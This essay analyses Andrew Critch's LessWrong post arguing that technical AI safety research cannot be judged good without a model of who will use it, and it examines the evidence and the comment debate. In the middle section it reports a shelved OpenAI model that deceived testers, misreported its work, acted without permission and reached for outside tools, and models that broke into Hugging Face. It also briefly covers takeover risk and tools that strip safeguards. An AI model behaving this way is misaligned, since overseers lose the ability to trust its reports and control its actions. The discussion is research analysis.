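# Andrew Critch's "Safety isn't safety without a social model"

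## What does the post claim, and what view does it reject?

"Safety isn't safety without a social model" is an essay of about a thousand words that the AI researcher Andrew Critch published on the forum LessWrong on 14 June 2024. It is about technical AI safety, which is research on methods that make AI systems less likely to cause harm, as distinct from laws, institutions and norms. Critch argues that no result in this field is good for humanity in itself, because its effect depends on who gets hold of it and what they do with it. He concludes that researchers who want to help have to think about those people too.

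Critch has a doctorate in mathematics from the University of California, Berkeley, and works there about one day a week as a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He also runs a company, Encultured AI. He posted the essay on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, decision-making and AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. The forum has long been a main venue for debate about whether AI could destroy humanity, so Critch was writing for the people most likely to hold the view he rejects. By 2026 readers' votes had given the essay a score of 368, higher than anything else he had posted there since the end of 2022.

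Critch rejects the belief that some technical fields are sure to do good, which his subtitle calls "the myth of per se technical safety". He says that no such field exists, and that neither alignment nor technical safety is an exception. The belief is understandably appealing because it would let technically talented people who want to do good focus on technical problems and leave corporate ethics and geopolitics to others. Alignment can seem like such a field. The word usually means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers or users intend, though some writers reserve it for goals that are good for humanity. Critch's examples use the first sense, and he often puts the word in quotation marks.

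Critch bases his claims on a decade and a half of watching the debate about threats to human existence and on thousands of hours of conversation. He says he is confident in the claims but much less confident that he can persuade anyone of them. He cites no studies or figures. He argues by giving examples and distinguishing ideas that people tend to merge, under the headings of two "myths".

### The first myth: some advances are safe in themselves

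According to the first myth, advances in safety or alignment help humanity whatever state humanity is in. Critch replies that people can misuse every such advance, and that whether an idea is safe depends on "the human environment in which the idea lands". His three examples are obedience, truthfulness and interpretability, all of which safety researchers work towards. In the first two, an AI helps somebody build an unsafe AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do). In the third, interpretability leads to faster development.

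Obedience is one example. A researcher might find a better way to make a model do what its user intends, and a company might build the method into a coding assistant. The assistant then writes better code for all its users, including engineers working on a more powerful system that nobody knows how to control. It helps those engineers even though the safety technique has not failed. Critch remarks that people used to regard AI helping to build AI in this way as extreme science fiction, and that by 2024 it was standard practice.

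Interpretability is the study of which parts of a model do what, and why the model produces its outputs. Safety researchers want it so that they can find dangerous tendencies before they show in the model's behaviour. But a developer who can see why a model fails at a task can also fix the failure sooner and start on the next model earlier. This can happen without anyone having bad intentions or making a sinister request. Critch adds that the faster pace could "possibly" worsen the race between companies to build the most capable systems.

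Truthfulness is a simpler example. An AI designed to tell people the truth can answer their questions about building AGI correctly, which can help an engineer who is stuck on a design problem solve it.

These cases are awkward for anyone who believes in per se safety because the harm comes from the technique working. A better technique would not remove the harm and might well add to it. But the examples show only that harmful uses exist, and Critch does not try to weigh them against the good ones. The same coding assistant can write tests that catch dangerous behaviour, and the same interpretability tool can give a company reason to hold a model back. The examples also rely on a fair assumption about society, that somebody is trying to build AGI without knowing how to make it safe.

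### The second myth: safety research against shorter timelines

The second myth concerns how people sort research. They commonly place safety research at one end of a line and capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more, at the other. Critch objects that people equate this contrast with another, between making humanity safer and shortening timelines (estimates of how long it will be until someone builds AGI). This confuses what a piece of research is for with what happens in the world afterwards, and leads people to conclude that a paper on alignment must make humanity safer and a paper on capabilities must bring AGI closer.

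Critch has three objections, which he letters (a) to (c).

Objection (a) is that advances in safety and alignment "almost always" shorten timelines. If a method makes an AI system do what people want, companies adopt it almost at once. Their products then work better for users and bring in more money, and their internal tools work better for developers and speed up engineering. Both effects bring AGI closer. This is a claim about how companies behave, and the evidence for it has to come from outside the essay.

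Critch says (a) is not a complaint about how quickly AI products are released, though readers tend to hear it as one. He was glad that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its GPT-4 model quickly, because the release helped the public come to grips with what was happening, but he was not glad about chief executive Sam Altman's plan for a seven-trillion-dollar computing cluster.

In its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI called it a "false dichotomy" to talk about safety and capabilities separately, because its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Critch uses the same phrase about a different pair, a safer humanity and shorter timelines. The two positions are compatible but have different implications for researchers. OpenAI was explaining why a company should advance safety and capabilities together, whereas Critch is warning safety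 researchers that they cannot tell from the name "safety" what their work will lead to.

Objection (b) carries over the answer to the first myth: technical safety advances sometimes make humanity less safe.

Objection (c) is that shortening timelines can itself make humanity safer, at least in some situations. Critch's only example is the "compute overhang" argument, which he covers in one sentence.

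### The compute overhang argument

The supply of compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on) grows every year, whether or not anyone has worked out how to build AGI. If someone works it out soon, the new system will have little spare hardware to expand into, and its abilities can grow only about as fast as people can supply more chips. If the same discovery comes twenty years later, the first AGI will have many more machines it could use, and it may go from impressive to overwhelming before anyone has time to respond. If this argument is right, AGI would be safer if it were built earlier.

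People use the term "overhang" loosely. *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a short forum post, reports that some of the writer's friends gave different answers when asked what it meant. The post suggests that an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. Critch uses the term slightly differently, to mean a surplus of hardware already in place when AGI arrives.

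The argument was familiar by 2024. *Planning for AGI and beyond* reports that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was short timelines with a slow takeoff, partly because short timelines would leave "less of a compute overhang". (Takeoff is the passage from the first AGI to much more powerful successors.) *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* gives a longer version of the argument, although its two writers do not fully accept the conclusion. On this argument, a slow takeoff is safer because safety work and regulation have a chance of keeping up. It is more likely if AGI comes soon, because there is less spare compute and only a handful of companies, all of them Western when the piece appeared, would have to coordinate. A month during takeoff is also more useful than a month before it, because researchers can then experiment on very powerful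 systems. The writers concede that long timelines with a slow takeoff would be better still, if both were possible.

A reader of that piece objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because the technology mostly determines its speed. The reader then used invented numbers to illustrate a choice companies do have, whether to hurry. If takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, hurrying cuts humanity's chance of survival from 1 percent to zero. If overhangs matter and alignment is merely tricky, hurrying raises that chance from 5 percent to 50. If the two scenarios are equally likely, the overall chance of survival is 25 percent with hurrying and 3 percent without it. But the whole advantage comes from the second scenario, so someone who thinks overhangs matter little has no reason to accept the result.

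The compute that builds up during a delay could go into protection instead of a sudden jump. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses an economic model in which a lab's compute quadruples every year. A lab that starts a year late can follow the same development path at the original pace using an eighth of its compute instead of half, leaving the rest for other things, including safety research. In Gan's model, though, a regulator binds the lab to a rule about how it divides its compute. Without such a rule, the lab might use the surplus to catch up.

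This somewhat weakens the overhang argument for haste, but it hardly affects objection (c), because Critch needs only one plausible situation in which sooner is safer. And whether a delay is dangerous depends on who controls the hardware and what rules they must follow, which is the kind of fact he wants researchers to consider.

### Why the words stay blurred

To explain why people keep merging these ideas, Critch uses a term he had coined the year before, "conflationary alliance", which means a coalition of people who unite behind a valued word while meaning different things by it. *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023) describes about thirty long, informal conversations in which he asked people what they meant by "consciousness". They gave seventeen different answers, including introspection, being awake, and a sense of where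 one's body is. More than four in five seemed surprised when he told them what others had said, yet nearly all of them agreed that consciousness was valuable.

Such an alliance grows because of the confusion, since each additional meaning brings in the people who care about it. Members resist attempts to define the word precisely, sometimes on purpose and sometimes out of habit, because a precise definition could split the alliance into smaller groups. The conversations are weak evidence about consciousness, since Critch took few notes and reported from memory, which some readers criticized, but the mechanism is plausible without them. In that earlier post, he also listed "alignment" and "safety" as words that might work the same way, without arguing the case.

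In the 2024 essay, Critch tells readers to expect this, and adds "security" and "existential safety" to the list. "AI safety" could serve because it can describe a chatbot that does not insult customers, a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack, or the survival of the human species. People who care about any of these can unite under the one name. But the shared name makes it harder for a researcher to work out what a result will do. A method that makes a product safer to sell has the same label as one that makes extinction less likely, which can lead people to credit the first with the merits of the second.

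### The advice, and three versions of the thesis

The essay's one piece of practical advice is that researchers should build what Critch calls a social model, an explicit account of who will receive their work and how people, companies and governments will use it. He would especially like more technical staff at AI organisations to do this. He gives no worked example, and he says he would have liked to offer a simple test for which areas of AI are safe to advance, but has none. He expects some readers to feel morally disoriented by this and to retreat to a simpler picture of "the good kind" of research. He also warns that the world is confusing partly because other people can study a researcher's ambitions and exploit them.

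Critch asks readers not to treat the post as an argument for or against any particular research area, safety, alignment, corporations or governments. An interpretability researcher could agree with the whole post and continue the same work, provided they had considered how the results would be used.

Critch states his thesis at different strengths, so it is less clear how much a reader has to accept. He says that people can misuse every advance, and that whether an advance helps or harms depends on the society that receives it. In the comments, a reader suggested that research on aligning AI with human flourishing might be more helpful than most. Critch agreed that flourishing was the right aim and restated his "key claim" that, in practice, without a social model, no area of purely technical AI research can be "adequately checked for whether it will help or hinder human flourishing".

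In the essay the claim about misuse and the claim about dependence on society come one after the other, as if they were the same point. They are not, and a little notation shows the gap. Write *B*(*a*, *s*) for the good that an advance *a* does in a society *s*, and *H*(*a*, *s*) for the harm. The net effect is

*V*(*a*, *s*) = *B*(*a*, *s*) − *H*(*a*, *s*).

The claim that people can misuse every advance means that, for each *a*, *H* is above zero in at least some societies. This doesn't imply that society decides whether the advance helps or harms, which would mean that *V* is positive in some societies and negative in others. *H* can be above zero everywhere while *V* never drops below zero. For example, people can misuse seat belts, since a bank robber who wears one in the getaway car may survive a crash that would have ended the robbery. But it is hard to describe a society in which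 seat belts do more harm than good.

Critch could answer that AGI is unlike seat belts because a single misuse might kill everyone and outweigh any benefit. That may be true, but he would have to show it for each advance by working out how much the advance adds to the danger and whether the same people would have built the same system without it.

The claim about checking concerns what anyone can know, so it could hold even if some advances were good in every society. To be sure that seat belts are such an advance, somebody had to find out whether people take more risks when they drive with them on. This claim is therefore the easiest of the three to defend. It is also the least alarming, because it implies only that researchers have something to find out. The stronger claim, that society decides the outcome, has to be supported by facts about who uses safety research and what they build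 with it. The essay's main fact of that kind is objection (a), that AI companies put such research to commercial use almost immediately.

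## Does safety research speed up AI development?

Critch argues that safety and alignment advances "almost always" shorten timelines, commercially by improving products and internally by giving developers better tools. Both routes are plausible, but "almost always" is harder to defend because it is a claim about how often this happens.

### How human feedback became a product

The best evidence for the commercial route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a system's outputs, a second model learns to predict which output they would prefer, and developers train the system to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Paul Christiano and other researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017. Several proposals rely on it to control AI systems that are more capable than people.

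*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's alignment team applied RLHF to GPT-3, a language model that often ignored instructions because OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word. About 40 contractors helped produce example answers for about 13,000 prompts and rankings of competing outputs for 33,000. The team called the resulting models InstructGPT. The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors chose InstructGPT 85 percent of the time.

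The extra training also took little computation. The final stage for the largest model used less than 2 percent of the computation that had gone into GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues, an alignment team at OpenAI, concluded that, for the tasks the company's customers cared about, spending on alignment was a more cost-effective way to improve the product than training larger models.

The InstructGPT team wanted companies to adopt its method for a safety reason. It worried that developers would skip any technique with a high "alignment tax", which is whatever a developer gives up by aligning a model, and leave powerful future systems unaligned. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, but the team recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of the kind of training used for GPT-3. The worry is sensible, but companies also have strong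 commercial reasons to use a technique with a low alignment tax.

OpenAI's customers were already using InstructGPT models when the paper appeared in March 2022. In November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in nearly the same way, so Critch's phrase "almost instantly" is fair here. The training also improved safety. On tasks where the model should use only the text it is given, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3.

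### When a misaligned model stays on the shelf

If alignment makes a model easier to sell, a lack of it should sometimes keep a model off the market. David Krueger, an AI researcher, calls this pattern a "ditch of danger" in the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*. Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful before anyone has good grounds to trust it. On this account, partial progress on alignment leads developers to deploy dangerous systems, because they collect the profit while everyone else shares the risk.

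In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. According to The News International's summary of the Journal's report, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to reach outside tools when that could be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision, and Ray (2026) quotes the company's explanation in the headline: *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

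The case supports Critch in one respect. OpenAI held back a finished model because it was misaligned, so a researcher who had fixed the misalignment in August would have brought the release forward. But OpenAI knew about the problem only because people had developed tests for it. Those tests are also safety research, and their immediate effect was to keep a more capable model off the market.

Safety work had already slowed OpenAI that summer, after models it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that the company stopped training new models for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and that the release of GPT-6 Astra was delayed by some weeks. OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber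 Threshold* (2026). These delays lasted weeks, and GPT-6 Astra still came out in early September, but even short delays are exceptions, and "almost always" allows few of them.

OpenAI's rival Anthropic took the opposite position in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. A company that believes in its safeguards has less reason to stop, whether or not it is right about them. This is a third way for safety work to speed development, and Critch does not list it.

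### The developers' own tools

The second route is AI's help with the laboratories' own programming and research. The question is how much of that help comes from alignment and how much from raw ability. The share of a company's code that AI writes would not answer this, because it rises both when models become more capable and when they get better at following instructions.

InstructGPT gives a cleaner comparison because the underlying model stayed the same. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT, the aligned version of GPT-3, answered questions about computer code more reliably than GPT-3 did, although code made up a tiny part of the extra training. In the one example they discuss in detail, GPT-3 answered the question about half the time, and InstructGPT's answer was slightly wrong. They picked the prompts by hand and did not measure the difference systematically. So alignment training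 can make a model's existing abilities easier for programmers to use, but the size of the effect is unclear.

GPT-6.1 Astra is nearly the reverse case. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that observers expected the model to be much better at working without human help. OpenAI had planned to put it in Codex, its coding tool. But an engineer can't leave a long job to an assistant that misreports which steps it has completed, because checking the work uses up the time saved. Developers depend more on honest reporting, and on the model staying within its instructions, as they hand over longer jobs. Alignment probably matters more to this route now than it did in 2022, when an assistant might complete a few lines of code at a time.

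Alignment tests can also delay a laboratory's own use of a model. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". A new model has to pass before staff can use it for any work, including developing the next model.

### What safety benchmarks measure

A few cases from one company can't establish "almost always". The closest thing to a broad survey is *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which appeared a month after Critch's essay. *Safetywashing* examined whether benchmarks that researchers describe as measuring safety actually measure general ability. The title refers to misrepresenting capability gains as safety progress.

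They took 26 chat models and twelve tests of ability in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They put every test on the same scale and looked for the weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most. If *B* is the table of scores, with a row for each model, and *PC*₁ is the list of weights, then the capability score of model *i* is

score(*i*) = (*B* · *PC*₁)ᵢ.

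This number accounted for about 71 percent of the variation between the models. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means safer behaviour. A correlation of 100 percent means the two orders are the same, zero means they are unrelated, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average.

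| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model answers questions about long passages correctly | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| RMS calibration error | Its confidence matches its accuracy | 20.1% |
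| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts designed to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general ability. QuALITY is included because researchers use it to study how people might supervise systems smarter than themselves, but the correlation suggests that it is mostly a reading test. MT-Bench is the most relevant to InstructGPT, since OpenAI trained that model to satisfy human preferences. People prefer competent answers, so a model can become more "aligned" in this sense just by becoming more competent.

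The biosecurity exception is not very informative, because a model that knows more in general will almost inevitably know more about pathogens. The sycophancy exception is more informative. More capable models flattered their users more, so a developer who wants to stop flattery has to do something other than build a bigger model. Resistance to jailbreaks also did not improve with capability. Safety research on these properties is therefore clearly different from capabilities research.

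The table doesn't settle whether Critch is right. Its correlations show that more capable models score higher on many safety tests. Critch claims that safety work speeds up development, which a correlation across finished models can't test. The exceptions don't refute him either, because he argues that safety work speeds up development through sales and productivity. For example, OpenAI says that new safety training made GPT-6 Astra much more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Such resistance may make a company more willing to sell a model even if it adds nothing to the model's intelligence.

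The Center for AI Safety (2024), the nonprofit where several of the study's authors worked, later summarised the finding more strongly, writing that most language-model benchmarks correlate highly with capability, "even safety benchmarks". The paper's figure of "around half" is the better guide. That figure covers models from 2024 and earlier, such as Llama-3, and the paper recommends rechecking regularly as training methods change.

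### Ngo's way of keeping the distinction

In *Defining alignment research* (August 2024), AI researcher Richard Ngo tries to preserve the distinction between safety and capabilities research, which is in doubt if half the tests labelled "safety" measure ability. Ngo doesn't mention Critch's essay but starts from a similar complaint, that nobody can reliably sort research by its effects. He lists alignment work that has advanced capabilities or plausibly will, starting with RLHF. The list also includes scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI on tasks they can't easily check. AI critics built for that purpose found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that reviewers had rated flawless, and training on cleaner data improves a model.

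Ngo therefore sorts research by whether it targets a model's average performance or its worst behaviour, and by whether it is engineering, a study of behaviour, or a study of the "cognition" inside the model. The worst behaviour may be rare and may appear only when the model predicts that nobody will notice. Capabilities research is mostly engineering to improve average performance, and scaling (training larger models) is the standard example. Alignment research is mostly scientific work to understand cognition well enough to rule out the worst cases. RLHF falls in between, as engineering with some attention to bad cases.

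This definition avoids Critch's criticism because it implies nothing about timelines. It still distinguishes safety from capabilities, but doesn't assume that safety work is good for humanity. The benchmark study gives it some support, since more capable models were not automatically better at resisting jailbreaks, which is a worst-case property. But the study's results only partly match the definition. ImageNet-A, a collection of natural images chosen to fool image classifiers, also seems to be a worst-case test, yet scores on it correlated at 97.9 percent with ordinary accuracy. Ren and colleagues take such surprises as a reason to measure each benchmark and distrust verbal categories altogether.

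Even research in the far corner of Ngo's scheme is not reliably harmless. The standard example is agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which specialised in this field, kept some of its work secret because it thought the results might advance AI capabilities.

Interpretability is also closer to the alignment side, and there is little evidence that it speeds up development. It has had no commercial success on the scale of InstructGPT. Ngo only predicts that it will draw more capable behaviour out of models, for instance by adjusting their internal activity while they run. Ren and colleagues left interpretability out of their survey because it had no well-established benchmarks. Critch may turn out to be right about interpretability, but unlike RLHF, it is not yet a proven case.

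### How fast would AI have advanced anyway?

All this evidence has a selection problem. RLHF, for example, is famous because it worked and companies adopted it. A fair test of "almost always" would start from a list of safety results made before anyone knew which ones companies would adopt, including the many papers that no company ever used, and then check what each one changed. Nobody appears to have done this. It is quite possible that a handful of safety papers have a large effect on timelines and most have no measurable effect.

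Even for RLHF, the size of the effect depends on what would have happened without it. Other research groups were already teaching language models to follow instructions by training them on large collections of ordinary language tasks, with no particular concern for alignment. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on two such collections, FLAN and T0. Against a common baseline, contractors preferred the FLAN and T0 versions less than 30 percent of the time and InstructGPT 73 percent of the time. The alternative was clearly worse for OpenAI's customers in early 2022, but its developers would have kept improving it, and any company selling a language model had reason to want one that followed instructions. The alignment team brought the boom in AI investment forward by months if that work would have led to a popular chatbot by 2023, or by years if it would have taken until 2026.

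## Can a technical advance be good whatever society receives it?

Safety research could bring AGI closer and still be good for humanity, provided it removes more danger than the earlier arrival adds. Several readers argued this in some form in the comments on Critch's post, where the disagreement is easier to identify than in the post itself.

Most commenters agreed with Critch. Raemon, who selected the post for LessWrong's curated list, called its overall point true and important, but disagreed with or was unsure about some of the examples. By June 2026 the post had 41 comments and three reviews, and LessWrong listed it as the seventeenth-highest-scoring post of 2024. Readers also vote on older posts in an annual review, which selected Critch's and 49 others from the 4,826 written that year. In its summary for the resulting collection, LessWrong wrote that safety advances "usually" shorten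 timelines, whereas Critch had written "almost always".

### If loss of control is the larger danger

One reader was unconvinced because the conclusion depends on what "alignment" means and on which disaster is more likely. If an obedient AI helped somebody destroy the world, this reader would say that alignment had succeeded and things had gone wrong anyway. If the main danger is that nobody can specify a goal that is safe for a powerful AI to pursue, and obedience to the wrong people is a much smaller danger, then work on obedience helps on average across the ways things might turn out. A researcher could do this work without studying who will use the results, possibly even if it shortened timelines. The reader complained that Critch had presented the consequences of his own beliefs about AI as the correction of a logical error.

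An invented example shows how much this objection achieves. Let *L* be the chance of loss of control, an outcome in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop them. Let *M* be the chance of catastrophic misuse if people do keep control. The total risk is

*L* + (1 − *L*)*M*.

Suppose a new technique makes AI systems more obedient and cuts *L* from 0.30 to 0.20. Obedient systems are also more useful to people who mean harm, so *M* goes up. If *M* rises from 0.05 to 0.08, the total falls from 0.335 to 0.264 and the technique is worth having. If *M* rises from 0.10 to 0.30, the total grows from 0.37 to 0.44. When *M* starts at 0.10, the technique does net harm if it pushes *M* above 0.2125.

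The technique has the same effect on the machines in both cases, and only its effect on people differs. Experiments on a model can't measure that difference, because it depends on who gets the system, what they want and who can stop them. This supports Critch's argument, but the objector also has a point, because in the second case misuse must become more than twice as likely before the technique does net harm. How far misuse can rise before that happens depends heavily on *L*. The next table assumes a technique that removes a third of the danger of loss of control, with *M* starting at 0.10.

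| *L* before and after | *M* at which the benefit disappears |
|---|---|
| 0.90 → 0.60 | 0.775 |
| 0.30 → 0.20 | 0.2125 |
| 0.03 → 0.02 | 0.109 |

Someone who expects loss of control by default can ignore almost any plausible increase in misuse, but for someone who puts *L* at 3 percent, an increase of one percentage point is enough to cancel the benefit. So the reader was right that Critch's conclusion is not a matter of logic alone. It also depends on *L*, which well-informed people disagree about enormously. A popular explanation is that each side is serving its own interests, but Michael Nielsen finds this too glib in *ASI existential risk*, since many of the people who worry about extinction gave up the chance of a fortune to work on safety.

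The example also assumes, in the objector's favor, that the technique lowers *L*, which Critch would dispute. In his example, an obedient coding assistant helps somebody else build an AGI that nobody can control. *L* has to cover every developer, so a technique could make one company's model safer and still raise *L*. Another reader thought Critch should have written about a dictator who uses a corrigible AI (one that accepts correction from the people in charge of it) to stay in power. That would be a case of *M* rising, and it is easier to picture.

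### Is misuse the lesser evil?

The arithmetic so far treats loss of control and misuse as equally bad. A commenter called dr_s wrote that almost no human misuse could be worse than what a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) would do if it were completely out of control. On this view, technical safety is necessary but not sufficient for a good outcome. If loss of control counts as twice as bad as misuse, the technique that looked harmful under equal weighting slightly reduces expected harm, from 0.67 to 0.64.

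This ranking is debatable, however. An AI that is indifferent to people might kill them all, but a cruel ruler with an obedient superintelligence could keep them alive and make them suffer for as long as the ruler liked. Tom Davidson raised this possibility in a January 2025 post titled *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*. But nobody knows who would end up in charge, and it might be a fairly decent person.

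dr_s was hardly a defender of per se safety, since the same comment predicts that most scenarios with controllable AI still end with humanity nearly extinct and a few people ruling the rest. In the formula, that is a very high *M*, which makes progress on control less valuable. With *M* at 0.9, cutting *L* from 0.30 to 0.20 lowers the total only from 0.93 to 0.92, because most of the futures saved from loss of control still end in the other catastrophe. Even researchers who care only about loss of control therefore need some idea of *M* to know how valuable their work is.

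### Aiming at human flourishing

The commenter cousin_it argued that obedience, interpretability and truthfulness all defer to the user's values, so they are only as good as the user, and suggested that aligning AI to human flourishing instead might avoid this. Critch replied that nobody can check research without a social model.

Critch gave no example of how such research could go wrong, but one way is through the definition of flourishing. A method for training an AI to pursue flourishing needs a description of it, which the people who run the training choose. A company could use its own description, and a government could use one in which citizens flourish best when they don't criticise it. The commenter NickH pointed out that philosophers have argued about the concept for millennia without agreeing. NickH also worried that a powerful AI would never let the definition change, and asked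 who would want to live in the utopia of someone born 3,000 years ago.

David Krueger's talk *Sociotechnical AI safety* separates alignment to users from alignment to developers. Krueger imagines people suddenly becoming much smarter and exploiting every flaw in laws and norms that they aren't clever enough to exploit today. AI aligned to its users might have that effect, and the result could look a little like anarchy, though Krueger says society might adapt if the change came smoothly. He compares alignment to developers to Sam Altman alone waking up a million times smarter, which would concentrate power to an extreme degree. cousin_it's proposal avoids the anarchy because the AI no longer does whatever its user asks, but it leaves a great deal up to the developer.

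Another reader questioned whether anyone can build the social model Critch asks for. This reader said that people lack good models of almost any technology, even in hindsight, and that they make technologies humane slowly, through many separate choices and complaints. Cars became safer gradually, as people invented seat belts and airbags, fitted them and then required them by law. Asbestos and the chlorofluorocarbons that damaged the ozone layer did harm for years before anyone dealt with them. This is a problem for Critch as much as for cousin_it, because it suggests he is asking researchers for something nobody has managed for simpler inventions. A rough model may still be better than none. But the slow method relies on society surviving its early mistakes, and society might not survive them with the technology Critch is writing about.

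### An AI that works out human values for itself

The most direct challenge to the first "myth" came from a reader interested in value learning, in which an AI has to discover what people value instead of being given a fixed goal. Such a system would do research in the social sciences, gradually correct its picture of human values, and use the latest version as its target. If human values are a matter of objective fact, because evolution gave everyone much the same psychology, and if upbringing and culture make little difference, the process might arrive at nearly the same goal whether it started in North America or North Korea, and whatever its builders wanted.

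If all this is true, the final result of at least one technical advance hardly depends on society. The reader called the assumptions strong and agreed with Critch about most other techniques. The assumptions are probably stronger than they look. Even if evolution had given everybody the same desires, people could still be in conflict, since two people who both want to be in charge have incompatible aims. An AI that understood both perfectly would still need a rule for settling the dispute.

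The builders also have to let the process run. A dictator who saw the system drifting away from the regime's interests could switch it off, or have the engineers apply the same method to one person's values. To resist this, an AI would have to be powerful before it had finished learning what people want. So who receives the technique still matters at the start.

### Demonstrations, tests and their audience

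A more modest exception is work that shows people how dangerous AI is. One reader proposed this as an amendment to Critch's first myth, calling such work "overwhelmingly positive" because it strengthens safety culture. The reader gave two examples. BadLlama, which the reader cited at least once a week, shows that people can remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama models. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* describes tests for especially worrying abilities.

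Another reader replied that all of this work had been public. If a shady private company did the same research and kept it secret, the company would just have a better way of getting round Llama's safeguards. The benefit therefore depends on publication and on somebody acting on what they read, which are facts about society. Publication also has a downside, because people who want to strip the safeguards from a model can read the same paper. These examples may well have done more good than harm, but the argument that they did already relies on a small social model of how lawmakers, developers and criminals would use the research.

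The commenter LTM illustrated how such a model can reassure. A carmaker that gets better at steering its self-driving cars around pedestrians also gets better at steering them into pedestrians, but nobody expects it to hit people deliberately, because it would lose its business. LTM thought similar institutions could exist for AI safety, vetting research and releasing it only when it is beneficial, but that they did not exist yet.

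A reader who agreed with Critch warned against using dual use (the fact that the same result can serve good and bad purposes) as an excuse to avoid alignment research. Having avoided dual-use work would be "cold comfort" if AGI arrived and nobody had a good plan for aligning it. Critch's post does not say otherwise, so this is more of a caution to his readers than an objection to him. The reader also argued that researchers have to guess whether a project will help alignment more than capabilities. Optimists will do too much and cautious people too little, so the projects that go ahead are disproportionately those whose risks somebody has underestimated. The reader recommended more work on strategy, which the field, like most sciences, tends to neglect in favour of particular projects.

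### Power in few hands

Critch's three examples of misuse all involve faster progress or an unsafe AGI. He does not discuss the danger, raised by dr_s and others in the comments, that a small group could dominate everyone else with AI that works perfectly well. Writers on AI risk have since paid this danger much more attention. AI Frontiers' *We’re Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* observes that lists of existential risks from AI increasingly include concentration of power.

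Hadshar (2025) points out in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that power is already concentrated. Almost six billion people, for example, live in countries without free and fair elections. But power is still spread quite widely, since no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 percent. In *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, Hadshar summarises several ways AI could change this. Automation makes human labour less valuable and allows a small group to command a huge workforce of AI systems. One developer might also get far ahead of the rest if AI began to improve itself very quickly.

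Obedient AI makes this danger worse. A ruler who wants to seize power today needs soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. An AI workforce that reliably does what its operator wants removes that obstacle. A LessWrong post also called *Extreme power concentration* argues that if somebody solved alignment, people would matter less to those in control, and states could become more stable and more totalitarian than any before them. *Machines of Faithful Obedience* is far more hopeful but begins from similar premises. It assumes researchers can build AI that follows the intent of its instructions and reports honestly on what it has done, but still holds that a good outcome is not guaranteed.

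A dictator whose AI already obeys him is a stronger case for Critch's thesis than the ones Critch chose. Critch's coding assistant does harm only if it helps build a second, uncontrolled system, and better alignment of that second system would prevent the harm. Better alignment does nothing to stop the dictator, because his AI already does what he wants.

The word "misuse" also fits some harms poorly. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar warned that power might become concentrated gradually, as well as through military coups and other deliberate grabs. A researcher who looked only for malicious users would miss the gradual kind. A company that lawfully replaces its staff with AI hasn't misused anything, but if every company does the same, most people could lose the bargaining power their work gives them.

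In one online discussion, a writer put the chance of gradual disempowerment or extreme power concentration at around 40 percent, and of a direct AI takeover at perhaps 10 percent after safeguards. If we use these guesses to set *L* at 0.10 and *M* at 0.40, the total risk is 0.46. Research that eliminated loss of control would reduce it to 0.40, whereas research that halved *M* would reduce it to 0.28.

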